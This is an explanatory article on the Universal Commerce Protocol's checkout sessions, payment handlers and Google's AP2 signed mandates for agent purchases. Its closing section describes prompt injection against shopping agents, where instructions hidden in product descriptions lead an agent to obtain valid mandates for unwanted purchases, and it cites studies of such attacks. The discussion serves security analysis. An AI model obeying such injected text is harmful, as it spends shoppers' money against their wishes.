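Once a platform knows what a retailer supports, it can start a purchase, which UCP handles in a checkout session. The retailer's system keeps the session, and the platform changes it by sending requests. Google's demonstration flower shop, built on the January release, shows the first two requests.

### Buying a bouquet

The sample platform that Handa and Gupta use asks for one `bouquet_roses` and gives the name and email address of the buyer, John Doe. It sends no price. The shop's system looks up the item, opens a session with its own ID, and returns a price and total of 3500 cents. It also replaces the platform's label for the item, "Red Rose", with the shop's own title, "Bouquet of Red Roses".

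Next, the platform sends the discount code `10OFF`, without knowing what it is worth. The shop's system works out the 10% and returns these totals:

```json
"totals": [
  { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 3500 },
  { "type": "discount", "amount": 350 },
  { "type": "total", "amount": 3150 }
]
```

The demonstration ends there, with the bouquet unpaid. A session has five operations in all. With REST, Universal Commerce Protocol turns them into these web requests:

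| Operation | Web request | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Create | `POST /checkout-sessions` | Opens a session for the chosen items |
| Get | `GET /checkout-sessions/{id}` | Reads the session as it stands |
| Update | `PUT /checkout-sessions/{id}` | Replaces what the platform sent before |
| Complete | `POST /checkout-sessions/{id}/complete` | Sends the payment and places the order |
| Cancel | `POST /checkout-sessions/{id}/cancel` | Ends the session without an order |

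An update replaces the earlier data, so a platform adding a discount code must also resend the rest of the order. In the flower-shop example, the platform resends the bouquet but leaves out John Doe's name and email address, and the shop keeps them anyway. A shop that followed Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* more strictly could delete them, so developers should not copy this omission.

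The Complete request carries the payment data, usually a token. If the request succeeds, the retailer's system creates the order and returns its ID with a link to the order on the retailer's site. The retailer must also email a confirmation to the shopper.

An AI agent can normally do everything in a checkout session except place the order. After filling in the session and choosing an address, it must send the shopper to an ordinary screen with predictable behaviour to check and confirm the order. The agent can place the order itself only if the purchase has signed mandates, which are digital statements of what the shopper authorised.

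A session lasts six hours unless the retailer sets a different expiry time, so a shopper who returns the next morning will usually need a new one. An open session doesn't guarantee that the retailer has reserved the items.

### Who works out the price

The platform sends the chosen items, quantities, address, delivery option and discount codes. The retailer's system returns the results, including prices, tax, delivery costs and the total. Amazon divides the work the same way in its instructions for selling through its Alexa+ assistant. Alexa+ sends the delivery address if it has one, and the retailer's system checks the address, calculates shipping and tax, and returns new totals. A payment company can also act as an intermediary between the platform and the retailer. In Adyen's version, the platform opens the session with Adyen, which checks stock, tax and shipping with the retailer before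 it replies.

The retailer's system also determines the currency. Amounts are whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit, so 3500 can mean $35.00, 3,500 yen or 3.500 Kuwaiti dinars. Whole numbers avoid the small errors that computers make with decimal fractions, but prices for goods sold by weight still need rounding. In an example from the August release, bananas cost $0.79 a pound and the shopper orders 1.5 pounds, which comes to 118.5 cents. The retailer's system rounds this to 119, and the platform must show that amount even if its own software would have rounded down.

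Retailers can also revise a quantity, provided they disclose the change. If the shop sells bananas only in quarter-pound increments and the platform requests 1.37 pounds, the shop's system can change the order to 1.25 pounds and attach a warning.

Some places require retailers to itemise taxes or fees, so the platform must display each main line of the totals in the sequence the retailer gives, without merging or hiding any. The platform may add up the lines as a check. If their sum doesn't match the total, it must still show the retailer's figures, but it must not complete the purchase on its own.

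The flower shop's totals would fail this check, because 3500 + 350 is 3850, not 3150. The January example lists the discount as a positive number, so software needs a separate rule to subtract it. The current release requires a negative number, −350, so the lines add up to 3150.

Each session also has a list of links that the platform must show, such as the retailer's privacy policy and terms of service. Retailers can add their refund policy, shipping policy and frequently asked questions. The flower shop returns an empty list, which satisfies the format, but UCP describes the list as mandatory for legal compliance, so a real shop would probably need to fill it in.

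### From incomplete to completed

The retailer's system gives every session one of six statuses, which have been the same since January.

| Status | Meaning | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong, and the platform should try to fix it | `ready_for_complete`, `requires_escalation` or `canceled` |
| `requires_escalation` | The shopper has to do something on the retailer's page | `completed`, `incomplete` or `canceled` |
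| `ready_for_complete` | The platform can place the order | `complete_in_progress` or `completed`; `incomplete` or `requires_escalation` if a problem turns up; `canceled` |
| `complete_in_progress` | The retailer's system has accepted the Complete request and is processing it | `completed` or `canceled` |
| `completed` | The order exists | Nothing; the session can no longer change |
| `canceled` | The session is invalid or has expired | Nothing; the platform can start a new session |

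A typical session starts as `incomplete`, becomes `ready_for_complete` once the shopper has given an address and chosen a delivery option, and ends as `completed`. The flower shop skips the first stage. Its profile lists delivery, but the session is `ready_for_complete` before it has a delivery address. A real florist would presumably return `incomplete` and ask for one.

If the retailer's system can create the order immediately, the session goes straight from `ready_for_complete` to `completed`. Otherwise it passes through `complete_in_progress`. The January release explained this status in one line, while the August release has strict rules for it. The platform can read the session from time to time, but it can't change the order or send another Complete request. It should try to cancel only if it has no other way to finish the purchase. Even then, it must treat the purchase as live until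 the retailer's system reports `canceled`, because the order could go through just as the platform tries to cancel it.

If the connection drops just after the platform sends the Complete request, the shopper may or may not have paid. As in OpenAI's protocol, the request carries a unique key, which UCP calls an idempotency key. Under the August rules, the platform first reads the session to see whether the order exists. If it still can't tell, it may resend exactly the same request with the same key. With a new key, the repeat would look like a second attempt to buy, and the shopper could pay twice.

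However, if an attempt clearly fails, the session returns to `ready_for_complete`, and the shopper tries again, the platform needs a new key, even if nothing in the order has changed. Otherwise the retailer's system might treat the new attempt as a copy of the failed one.

### Fix it, ask the shopper or hand over

The status gives the platform only a rough idea of what to do. The details come in messages, which can be errors, warnings or information. A message can point to a particular part of the order, such as `$.buyer.email` for the buyer's email address. Every error also has a severity:

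| Severity | What it means | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| `recoverable` | The platform can solve the problem through the API | Corrects the order and sends an update |
| `requires_buyer_input` | The retailer needs information that its API can't accept | Sends the shopper to the retailer's page |
| `requires_buyer_review` | The order has all its details, but the shopper has to approve it with the retailer | Sends the shopper to the retailer's page |
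| `unrecoverable` | There is no session to work on | Starts again or sends the shopper to the retailer's site |

The January version of the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* had no `unrecoverable` severity level. It also told retailers to send the severity `escalation` when they needed the shopper, although `escalation` was not one of the three levels it defined. The current release corrects this.

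UCP illustrates the process with an order that has three errors. The phone number has the wrong format (`recoverable`), the shopper has to choose a delivery window (`requires_buyer_input`), and the retailer requires extra verification for orders over $500 (`requires_buyer_review`). The platform should fix the phone number first, send an update and read the reply. If the other errors remain, it opens the `continue_url`, a link to the retailer's checkout. This way, shoppers only have to leave the assistant for problems the platform can't fix.

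A retailer must include a `continue_url` whenever the status is `requires_escalation`, and should include one in every other open session. The link can refer to a session stored on the retailer's system or contain the order itself. In both cases it should keep what the shopper has already entered, but this is only a recommendation, so a shopper could still arrive at an empty checkout if the retailer implements the link poorly.

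UCP recommends the severity "recoverable" for sold-out items, failed payments and addresses the retailer can't deliver to, so that the platform can deal with them in its own interface. This doesn't mean that the agent should make the decision. An agent can safely reformat a phone number without asking, but if the retailer can't deliver to the shopper's home, it should ask before using a saved office address. UCP doesn't specify which fixes need the shopper's approval, and the final review screen catches a bad guess only if the shopper reads it.

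The platform must also show every warning, and some warnings have stricter rules. In the documentation's example, a set of nut butters comes with the allergen notice "Contains: tree nuts". The retailer marks it as a disclosure, so the platform must keep it next to the product and can't let the shopper dismiss it. A platform that can't do this, such as a voice assistant with no screen, must send the shopper to the retailer's checkout.

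### Delivery, discounts and consent

The base checkout has no delivery address, because someone buying an e-book doesn't need one. The fulfilment extension adds it. The July draft of the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Fulfillment Extension*, whose overall structure the August release kept, has four levels:

- A method, such as shipping or collection, covers certain items.
- Each method has a destination, which is an address or a shop.
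- The retailer's system sorts the items into groups, which are usually packages.
- Each group has options with a price, such as standard or express.

For example, a shirt and trousers might go to the shopper's home in one package, for $5 by standard shipping or $10 by express, while the shopper collects a pair of shoes from a branch in town. The retailer creates the packages and the options, and the shopper chooses among them.

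If the shirt and trousers are in different warehouses, the retailer might want to send two packages and let the shopper choose a speed for each. It can offer this only if the platform has declared in its profile that it can display several packages per method. Otherwise, the retailer's system has to combine the packages into one choice. The shopper can send the shirt to one address and the trousers to another only if the retailer's own profile lists the method as one that allows several destinations.

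Retailers can also invent new methods, such as `home_installation`. Each option has a title, a price and often a description, so the platform can show it without understanding the delivery method. If the shopper picks something the platform can't handle, the platform should use the `continue_url`. The April version, Universal Commerce Protocol's *Fulfillment Extension* (2026), allowed only shipping and pickup.

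The discount extension lets the platform send a list of discount codes. Each new list replaces the old one, and an empty list removes all the codes. The retailer's system can also apply discounts automatically, such as free shipping on orders over $30, and the platform can't remove these. In the January release of the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), discounts worked only in checkout, but they now also work in carts.

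When a discount code doesn't work, the retailer's system sends a warning with the reason, such as that the code has expired or the shopper has to log in first. It sends a warning rather than an error because an agent might handle an error without telling the shopper, who would then pay full price without knowing why.

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Discount Extension* also records the order in which discounts apply, since that order can change the price. Taking 20% and then $10 off a $100 cart leaves $70, while taking the $10 off first leaves $72. The retailer's system can also show how it divided the discounts between the items. In one example, a $60 T-shirt and $40 socks have $25 in discounts, with $15 off the T-shirt and $10 off the socks. If the shopper later returns the socks, this split makes it easier to see that they cost $30 after discounts.

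Some discounts depend on who the shopper is or how they pay. For example, if the platform claims that the shopper has the retailer's own card, the retailer's system can provisionally take 5% off. The purchase can't go through until someone proves or withdraws the claim. If the shopper switches to another card, the platform withdraws the claim and the price goes back up.

Buyer consent covers choices such as whether the retailer may send marketing emails or share the shopper's data. The April release of the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) had four yes/no fields, for analytics, preferences, marketing and the sale of data. A "yes" for marketing didn't show whether the shopper had chosen it or the box had been ticked by default.

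In the August release, Universal Commerce Protocol's *Buyer Consent Extension* fixes this by recording whether each answer is the retailer's default or a preference the shopper expressed through the platform. A shopper can also refuse marketing in general but agree to text messages. The platform can't present a default as the shopper's choice, or use a decision made for one retailer as evidence of consent at another.

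Under the rules, retailers choose their own defaults, which can be "yes", but they must still follow privacy law. Platforms decide what counts as a stated preference and which choices to show. If the shopper agrees to text messages but has given no phone number, the retailer's system should send a warning during the session, and it cannot complete the order until the platform resolves the problem.

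### The retailer's page inside the agent

The process described so far is called native checkout, in which the shopper stays in the platform's own interface. With embedded checkout, the platform shows the retailer's checkout page in a frame inside the assistant. Universal Commerce Protocol compares this with Payment Request, a web standard in which the browser displays its own payment form. In embedded checkout, the retailer controls the form, and the platform can offer to handle parts of it.

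The two sides first have to agree on how to work together:

1. The platform opens the session's `continue_url` in the frame. According to Google's *Embedded checkout*, it adds the protocol version, sometimes a token that the retailer uses to validate the session, and a list of the steps it wants to handle itself.
2. The page sends a message called `ec.ready`, which lists the steps that the retailer has agreed to delegate. The page can also ask for further authorisation.
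3. The platform confirms the version and sends whatever the page asked for, as Universal Commerce Protocol describes. At Shopify, the checkout doesn't appear until this answer arrives.
4. Once the checkout is visible, the page sends `ec.start`. It can then notify the platform of changes to the items, address, payment or totals.

Unlike notifications, requests need an answer. If the retailer has delegated the choice of address to the platform, the page sends `ec.fulfillment.address_change_request` when the shopper wants to change it. The platform opens its own address book, the shopper picks an entry, and the platform returns it to the page. The retailer's system then recalculates shipping and tax. This saves the shopper some typing while the retailer still runs the rest of its checkout.

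The January release of the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) also let the platform handle choosing the payment method and supplying the payment data. A retailer can refuse to delegate a step, or delegate it only to platforms it has approved.

Embedded checkout suits retailers with unusual forms because they don't have to translate every field into UCP, but it makes the agent less useful. In a web browser, the platform generally can't read another company's page inside a frame, so it gets only the information sent in messages. It might receive the new total, $20 higher, but not the fact that the shopper had added engraving.

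On its own services, Google makes native checkout the default and offers embedded checkout only to specific merchants that it has approved.

### When the last bouquet sells out

Suppose a shopper using Gemini wants a florist's last bouquet, but another customer buys it on the florist's website before the platform has opened a session. The florist's system then returns an `out_of_stock` error and no session. The platform can search again or send the shopper to the florist's site.

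If the bouquet sells during the session, the next reply should contain the same error, attached to the bouquet's line in the order. The platform can then remove the bouquet or suggest something else. However, it may not receive this error until it sends another request. In the worst case, the shopper finds out that the bouquet is sold out only after reading the final screen and confirming the purchase.

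The florist's system should then return the session as `incomplete` instead of creating an order. The agent can suggest tulips, but the shopper has to approve the new order, and the platform has to send a new Complete request with a new key.

Who gets the last bouquet depends on the florist's stock system, not on UCP. Under UCP, the platform should wait until the status is `completed` before telling the shopper that the purchase has succeeded. If the florist then discovers that the bouquet is missing or damaged, the refund has to go into the order record, because the session can no longer change.

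### When the shop needs proof of age or a custom choice

Suppose the shopper adds a bottle of wine. The base checkout has no field for proof of age, so the shop's system can return `requires_escalation` with a `requires_buyer_input` error and a `continue_url`. The platform opens the shop's page, where the shopper proves their age and can finish the purchase. If only the age check was missing, the session can also return to the platform.

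UCP treats statements about what a shopper is entitled to as claims, and any claim the retailer accepts needs proof before the order can go through. For example, the agent's statement that the shopper is old enough would not be sufficient.

Since August, an extension can also give the platform a task, called an action, to carry out during the session. In UCP's example, the shop takes $5 off for a student and includes an action with a link where the student can prove their status. The platform takes the student through the check, then reads the session again to see whether the discount is final. An age check could work the same way, but the retailer and the platform would both have to support an extension for it.

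Custom choices pose a similar problem. A line item in the base checkout has a product and a quantity, but no field for the words to engrave on a bracelet, such as "Happy birthday, Mum". The jeweller could create an engraving extension, but until platforms support it, the jeweller has to send shoppers to its own page or use embedded checkout.

UCP may not help the furniture retailer in Shopify's argument for the protocol. In UCP's own example, the need to choose a delivery window is a reason to hand the shopper over to the retailer, so the customer may still have to visit the website to pick a date.

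Some retailers' systems make shoppers finish even simple orders themselves. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* describes agents that create and manage UCP sessions, then give shoppers a link to the retailer's storefront to complete the purchase.

### After the order

Once an order exists, the order capability takes over from the checkout session. The initial record can reuse the items and delivery details from the session, and the retailer's system sends the platform updates by webhook as things change. In the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol, the record for the $265.50 suitcase has separate parts for what the retailer expects, what has happened to the goods and what has changed afterwards:

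| Part | What the suitcase order contains |
|---|---|
| `expectations` | One suitcase, by shipping, "Arrives in 2-3 business days" |
| `events` | Delivered to the front door at 10:30 on 11 January, with a tracking number and link |
| `adjustments` | Refund of one suitcase at 14:30 on 12 January, −26550 cents, "Defective item" |

The separation helps an agent answer questions about the order. If the shopper asks where the suitcase is, the agent can look at the events and compare them with the expected date. If the shopper asks about the refund, it can look at the adjustments. The sample refund has the status `completed`, but an agent should be careful about saying the money has arrived, because the shopper's bank may take a few days to show it.

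The suitcase adjustment also has a quantity of −1. If an order contained three suitcases and one was defective, the same entry would show that the refund covered only one.

Retailers may have to shorten their wording for a particular platform. For example, Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* limits the delivery description to 200 characters. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* handles the checkout and later updates for retailers that use Salesforce's software. Google was the first platform to go live on it, but Salesforce designed it to work with any compatible platform.

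The retailer's system signs the updates and sends them to a web address in the platform's profile. The platform checks the signature against the public keys in the retailer's profile. Without this check, anyone who found the address could report a false delivery, and the agent might tell the shopper that a parcel had arrived.

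## January 2026: how payment passes from the shopper's wallet to the retailer

Google's flower-shop demonstration ends before John Doe pays for his $31.50 bouquet. His card details are in a digital wallet, the shop charges cards through a payment service provider, and the platform connects the two. UCP gives the platform a standard way to find out which payment methods the shop accepts, get a token for one of them and pass it to the shop, but it doesn't move the money itself.

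### Payment instruments and payment handlers

A payment instrument is what the shopper pays with, such as a Visa card ending in 4242. A payment handler is the specification for obtaining and charging it. Google Pay, for example, is a credential provider, and `com.google.pay` is the handler it wrote.

UCP separates the two because a shopper can pay with the same card in several ways. John Doe may have saved his Visa card in both Google Pay and Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet. Each wallet has its own requests, token format and way of turning the token into a charge. If UCP's checkout schema described all of these, UCP would need a new release whenever a wallet changed one of them. With handlers, the wallet company publishes the rules, the retailer fills in its own settings, and the platform follows the rules to get a token.

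Three relationships make this work, which UCP calls the "trust triangle":

- The retailer and the provider already have a contract, and the retailer holds keys to the provider's system.
- The platform gets a token through the provider's interface, but the money never belongs to it.
- The platform gives the token to the retailer to finish the order.

UCP uses one term, "payment credential provider", for both wallets and payment service providers, but a purchase often involves one of each. A shop that takes Google Pay deals with Google for the token and with a company such as Adyen for the charge. If the shopper is using Gemini, Google is also the platform, so UCP's principle that platforms should not touch raw card details means that one part of Google should keep those details from another.

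### Paying for the bouquet with Google Pay

The payment has three steps. In the first, the shop advertises its handlers and settings. Here is what the florist might publish for Google Pay, without the links and API version numbers:

```json
"payment_handlers": {
  "com.google.pay": [ {
    "id": "gpay_flowers",
    "version": "2026-01-23",
    "config": {
      "environment": "PRODUCTION",
      "merchant_info": {
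        "merchant_id": "FLOWERS123",
        "merchant_name": "Flower Shop"
      },
      "allowed_payment_methods": [ {
        "type": "CARD",
        "parameters": {
          "allowed_card_networks": ["MASTERCARD", "VISA"],
          "allowed_auth_methods": ["PAN_ONLY"]
        },
        "tokenization_specification": {
          "type": "PAYMENT_GATEWAY",
          "parameters": {
            "gateway": "adyen",
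            "gatewayMerchantId": "FlowerShopUS"
          }
        }
      } ]
    }
  } ]
}
```

The `merchant_id` identifies the shop to Google. The last part gives the shop's payment service provider and the shop's account there, so Google Pay can prepare a payment for that provider. With `TEST` instead of `PRODUCTION`, Google supplies credentials that work only for testing.

The florist publishes this in its profile and repeats it in its checkout replies. Google checks the profile to see whether it can offer Google Pay.

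In the second step, John Doe picks his Visa card from Google Wallet, and the platform passes the shop's settings to Google Pay, which returns an encrypted payload. The shop takes no part in this step, so the raw card details never pass through its checkout API.

In the third step, the platform puts the payload into a payment instrument and sends it with the Complete request (the billing address is left out here):

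```json
{
  "payment": {
    "instruments": [ {
      "id": "pm_bouquet",
      "handler_id": "gpay_flowers",
      "type": "card",
      "selected": true,
      "display": { "last_digits": "4242", "brand": "visa" },
      "credential": {
        "type": "PAYMENT_GATEWAY",
        "token": "(encrypted payload)"
      }
    } ]
  },
  "signals": { "dev.ucp.buyer_ip": "198.51.100.7" }
}
```

The shop's system checks that `gpay_flowers` is a handler it advertised. The ID also identifies which provider's key the payment needs, which matters if the shop uses several providers. The system then sends the payload to Adyen, which decrypts it and asks John Doe's bank for $31.50. If the bank approves, the shop's system creates the order and marks the session `completed`. If the bank first wants to check that the shopper is the cardholder, the session's status changes to `requires_escalation` instead.

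The `signals` help the retailer spot fraud. They contain information that the platform has observed, such as the shopper's IP address, or that a third party can verify, but not the shopper's own claims.

In UCP's January release, the request had a single `payment_data` object instead of a list of payment instruments. It also had a `risk_signals` object, whose contents the retailer and platform had to agree on between themselves.

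With `PAN_ONLY`, the encrypted payload normally contains the primary account number (PAN), which is the number on the card, so the payload isn't always a token in the strict sense. Encryption protects the number on its way to the payment service provider. With Braintree, PayPal's payment service provider, Google puts a single-use token in the Complete request, and the retailer extracts and charges that token.

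A retailer that switches payment service providers has to change only a few settings in the handler. Checkout.com's *Accept a payment via Google AI* tells retailers to set `gateway` to `checkoutltd` and to use their public key as the `gatewayMerchantId`. The florist would also have to rewrite the code that sends charges to Adyen, but Gemini would only have to read the new settings.

Google also offers a `DIRECT` option, in which the retailer decrypts the payload itself and deals with the card networks. It is open only to retailers that can document the highest level of compliance with the card industry's security rules, so a small florist is unlikely to choose it.

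Developers can get the handler's version wrong. Google (2026) published the handler's specification as version 2026-01-23, and its guide for retailers still requires that date. UCP's August examples and the luggage shop's profile use 2026-08-25 for the same handler, so a retailer that wants to sell through Google should use the date in Google's guide.

### Shop Pay and a processor's own tokens

Shopify's *Shop Pay handler* needs much less from the retailer. Its only required setting is a `shop_id`, and its only instrument type is `shop_pay`. The retailer doesn't have to list card networks or name a payment service provider, probably because Shopify already has that information about its merchants.

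A payment service provider can also publish its own handler, which UCP calls a processor tokeniser. The retailer's settings give the address where the platform can exchange card details for a token. In an example from UCP's *Processor Tokenizer Payment Handler*, the platform receives the token `tok_a1b2c3d4e5f6` for a Visa card ending in 1111. It sends the token to the retailer, whose payment provider recognises it and charges the card.

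| | Google Pay | Shop Pay | Processor tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the handler | Google | Shopify | Usually the payment service provider |
| Retailer's main settings | Card networks, provider and account | Shop ID | Address for requesting tokens |
| Instrument type | `card` | `shop_pay` | `card` |
| Where the card details come from | Google Wallet | Shop Pay | The platform, or a form run by the provider |

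Adyen offers a working version of the third kind. In Adyen's *UCP Tokenization Handler*, the platform sends the shopper's payment credentials to Adyen and receives a token for one checkout session at one retailer. The platform must already have the credentials, so this route suits a company that stores its users' cards.

The exchange must also establish which retailer the token is for. The January version, UCP's *Business Tokenizer Payment Handler* (2026), had one mode in which the platform stated the retailer's identity and another in which the identity was implicit. A provider that serves thousands of shops from one address would need the identity stated.

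A retailer's settings for a handler can list a payment method that the handler can't process. For example, Stripe's handler, `com.stripe.payments`, is separate from Google Pay's. Its settings can include Link, Stripe's wallet, but the handler doesn't support completing a payment with Link. A platform's developers therefore have to read the handler's documentation as well as the retailer's profile.

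### Which payments the shopper sees

The retailer's system has to remove "buy now, pay later" from carts with subscriptions and drop regional payment methods that can't be used with the delivery address. The checkout reply lists the remaining payment methods.

The retailer's system also narrows the options within each handler. Suppose the florist accepts Visa, Mastercard and American Express through a tokeniser, but the platform's profile lists only Visa and Mastercard. The checkout reply should then list only those two. The platform must follow the reply, even if the florist's profile still lists American Express.

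Retailers can also suggest an order for the payment methods, perhaps because one leads to fewer abandoned purchases or less fraud. The platform can send the shopper's preferences to the retailer, and it decides when the two conflict. This gives Google some power over which wallet shoppers see first. The shopper normally pays with one instrument, although an extension now allows split payments.

### Why credentials travel one way

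Payment credentials go from the platform to the retailer and never back. If the florist's system repeated the token in its reply, a copy could end up in the platform's logs or in the text the AI model reads. The agent needs only the display details to tell John Doe that he paid with the Visa card ending in 4242.

The rule also limits who has to protect card data. Companies that store, process or transmit card numbers must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, which can mean regular audits. Under UCP, most platforms should fall outside the standard because they forward only data they can't read or use themselves. A platform that collects card numbers and sends them to a tokeniser must still comply.

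Retailers can reduce their duties but usually can't eliminate them. With Google Pay's gateway option, the florist passes on a payload it can't decrypt. The florist must still keep credentials out of its logs and avoid charging the shopper twice when the platform repeats a request. The heaviest duties stay with the wallets and payment service providers, which collect and store the card numbers. Under UCP's guidance, they should let credentials expire, for instance after 15 minutes for a token, and make sure that only the intended retailer can use them.

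None of this proves what the shopper agreed to buy. UCP's sample request for a Google Pay purchase doesn't include the total. The retailer knows the total from its own session, but has to trust that the platform showed it to the shopper and got their approval.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025, 13 days before OpenAI launched Instant Checkout. Payment systems assume that a person presses "buy" on a trusted page. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists three questions that arise when an agent presses it instead: whether the shopper authorised the purchase, whether the request matches what the shopper wanted, and who is accountable if it doesn't.

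AP2 records what the shopper authorised in a signed digital statement called a mandate. Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes the three kinds in the first version: a cart mandate for a shopper who is present, an intent mandate for one who isn't, and a payment mandate. The current version, 0.2, has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Each can be "closed", for one finished order, or "open", for an order the agent has yet to find.

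Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure login. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* said the move would keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing its payment standards, and AP2 is one of the starting points for that work.

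AP2 doesn't define carts, delivery or discounts, so it has to be used with a protocol like UCP that does. UCP has had an optional extension for AP2 since January 2026, originally called `dev.ucp.shopping.ap2_mandate` and now `dev.ucp.common.payment.ap2_mandate`. If the retailer and the platform both list the extension, the whole session has to use mandates. Neither side can go back to an ordinary checkout partway through, so an attacker can't avoid the checks by asking for one.

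### From the retailer's signature to the payment

Suppose the florist and the platform both support the extension. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* together give these steps:

1. The florist's system signs the checkout, including the bouquet, the session ID and the total of 3150 cents. It puts the signature in a field called `merchant_authorization`.
2. The platform checks the signature against the public key in the florist's profile. Only then can it show the checkout to John Doe.
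3. John Doe approves the purchase on a screen that no AI model controls, which AP2 calls a trusted surface. His approval produces two signed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The platform sends the florist both mandates in the Complete request. The checkout mandate has its own field, and the payment mandate travels inside the payment token.
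6. The florist's system checks the checkout mandate and passes the token to its payment service provider, which checks the payment mandate before charging the card.

The two mandates are linked by a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. Even a small change to the data gives a different hash. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* contains the hash of the signed checkout in the field `checkout_hash`, and the *Payment Mandate* contains the same hash in `transaction_id`.

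| Mandate | Main contents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The signed checkout and its hash | The retailer |
| Payment | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment instrument | The credential provider, the payment service provider and, where involved, the card network |

The shared hash stops a thief from attaching a payment mandate for the bouquet to an order for a television. It also gives John Doe some privacy, since the bank's side can see that he paid the florist $31.50 but doesn't need to see what he bought.

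But a small florist sells only a few bouquets, so someone with the hash could hash likely orders until one matched. The signed checkout therefore needs unpredictable data. AP2's main specification requires a type of signature that includes random data, while its security notes also accept random data in the checkout itself. UCP's documentation points out this conflict and argues that UCP's unique session IDs already solve the problem.

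Two programs can write the same order in JSON with different spacing or with the fields in a different sequence, and the signature would then fail even though the order hadn't changed. To prevent this, UCP has both sides convert the checkout to one standard form before they sign it or verify the signature. This matters more for a mandate than for an ordinary web request, because a mandate may pass through several companies' systems and serve as evidence months later.

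UCP allows two ways to prove that the shopper consented. In one, the shopper's wallet signs with a key tied to a digital credential from a bank or card network. In the other, the platform signs with its own key after the shopper consents, and the retailer trusts that the consent was real. The second is easier to introduce because shoppers need nothing new, but the proof depends on the platform being honest and secure.

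### If the total changes from 3150 to 3500

Suppose John Doe approves the bouquet at 3150 cents, but his discount code expires before the platform sends the Complete request. The florist's total is now 3500 cents.

The florist's system opens the checkout mandate and finds its own signature on a total of 3150. The signature is valid because the florist did make that offer. When the system compares the signed checkout with the current session, the session ID and bouquet match but the totals don't, so it can't complete the purchase. UCP's closest error code is `mandate_scope_mismatch`, for a mandate that belongs to a different checkout. The platform has to fetch a newly signed checkout, show John Doe the $35.00 price and get new mandates.

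Other ways of changing the total should fail at other points:

| What happens | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the signed checkout from 3150 to 3500 | The florist's signature no longer matches |
| The florist tries to charge 3500 with the payment mandate for 3150 | The payment service provider's check of the mandate |
| Someone attaches the payment mandate to another order for 3150 | The hash doesn't match |

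Under UCP, the retailer compares the session ID, the totals and the items. This list doesn't include the delivery address, which someone could change without affecting the price. A stricter rule in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* would detect a new address, because it requires the mandate's hash to match the retailer's latest signed checkout. Developers should follow both documents.

John Doe could instead sign open mandates in advance that let his agent spend up to $40 on this bouquet at this florist when he isn't there. The agent then signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the companies that receive them check that the order is within his limits. If the total rose to $35.00, the first closed mandates would still fail, but the agent could sign new ones without asking him.

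AP2's example of an open mandate is for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The shopper names the shoes and the shop, sets a maximum of $200 and gives the agent an hour, and the agent buys them for $199. Other requests are harder to express as limits. In another example from AP2's documentation, someone asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 has a standard limit for the price but none for "close to the main stage", so the agent would have to turn that into a list of acceptable tickets.

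An open mandate also creates a risk that the agent will buy twice. AP2's rules prohibit the agent from trying a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. But AP2 is designed for agents that may be attackers, so it can't depend on them to follow this rule. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, and it would be safer if AP2 required them to.

### What a mandate doesn't prove

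If all the checks pass, a mandate is good evidence that the retailer offered certain terms and that someone with an authorised key accepted them. It doesn't show that the agent understood the shopper. If John Doe asked for flowers without a strong scent and the agent chose heavily scented roses, the mandate would be just as valid.

It also doesn't show that the agent chose well, or that nobody misled it. AI models can mistake text they read for instructions, so an attacker can hide instructions in a product description or a message, which is called prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that it can't be prevented, so they aim to limit the damage. An agent with a $40 limit might buy the wrong bouquet, but it can't spend $400.

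How much that helps depends on the limits in the mandate. The agent normally drafts the mandate, so the draft may be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the request or read a malicious page. The shopper has to notice the error on the approval screen. They can see the actual order when they approve a closed mandate, but with an open mandate they approve only limits and may not see the purchase before it happens.

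*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) demonstrated this weakness by using prompt injection against a shopping agent built on AP2's first version. It concluded that an attacker who influences the agent before the signing can get a valid mandate for something the shopper didn't want. Stronger signatures would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to forge one.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined cases in which someone reuses a valid signed mandate or presents it in the wrong context. Version 0.2 added protections against such reuse.

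The most detailed study of version 0.2 is *Beyond the Mandate*, by Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (August 2026). They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five system designs. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight and ways to defend against them. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. The attacks are therefore possible in realistic software, but the study doesn't show how often they would succeed against a company with its own fraud checks.

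In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built mathematical models of AP2, ACP (from OpenAI and Stripe) and two other payment protocols. They used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of messages that broke security rules. Of their 86 test cases, 40 revealed previously undocumented problems, spread across the four protocols. Often every company had done its own check correctly, but the purchase as a whole no longer matched what the shopper had authorised. For each confirmed violation, the researchers added the missing link to their model and showed that the rule then held. This suggests that many of these problems can be fixed in the specifications, whereas prompt injection is a problem with the AI models themselves.

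### What Google's live checkout uses

Google's checkout in Gemini and AI Mode appears to use ordinary Google Pay credentials, not AP2 mandates. In its guide to the payment handler, Google tells retailers to expect an encrypted payload and pass it to their payment service provider, but doesn't mention mandates. If the AP2 extension were active, retailers would also have to sign every checkout reply and verify a mandate before completing the order, and Google would almost certainly include those steps in its instructions. Adyen, PayPal and Checkout.com also describe purchases through Google as Google Pay payments.

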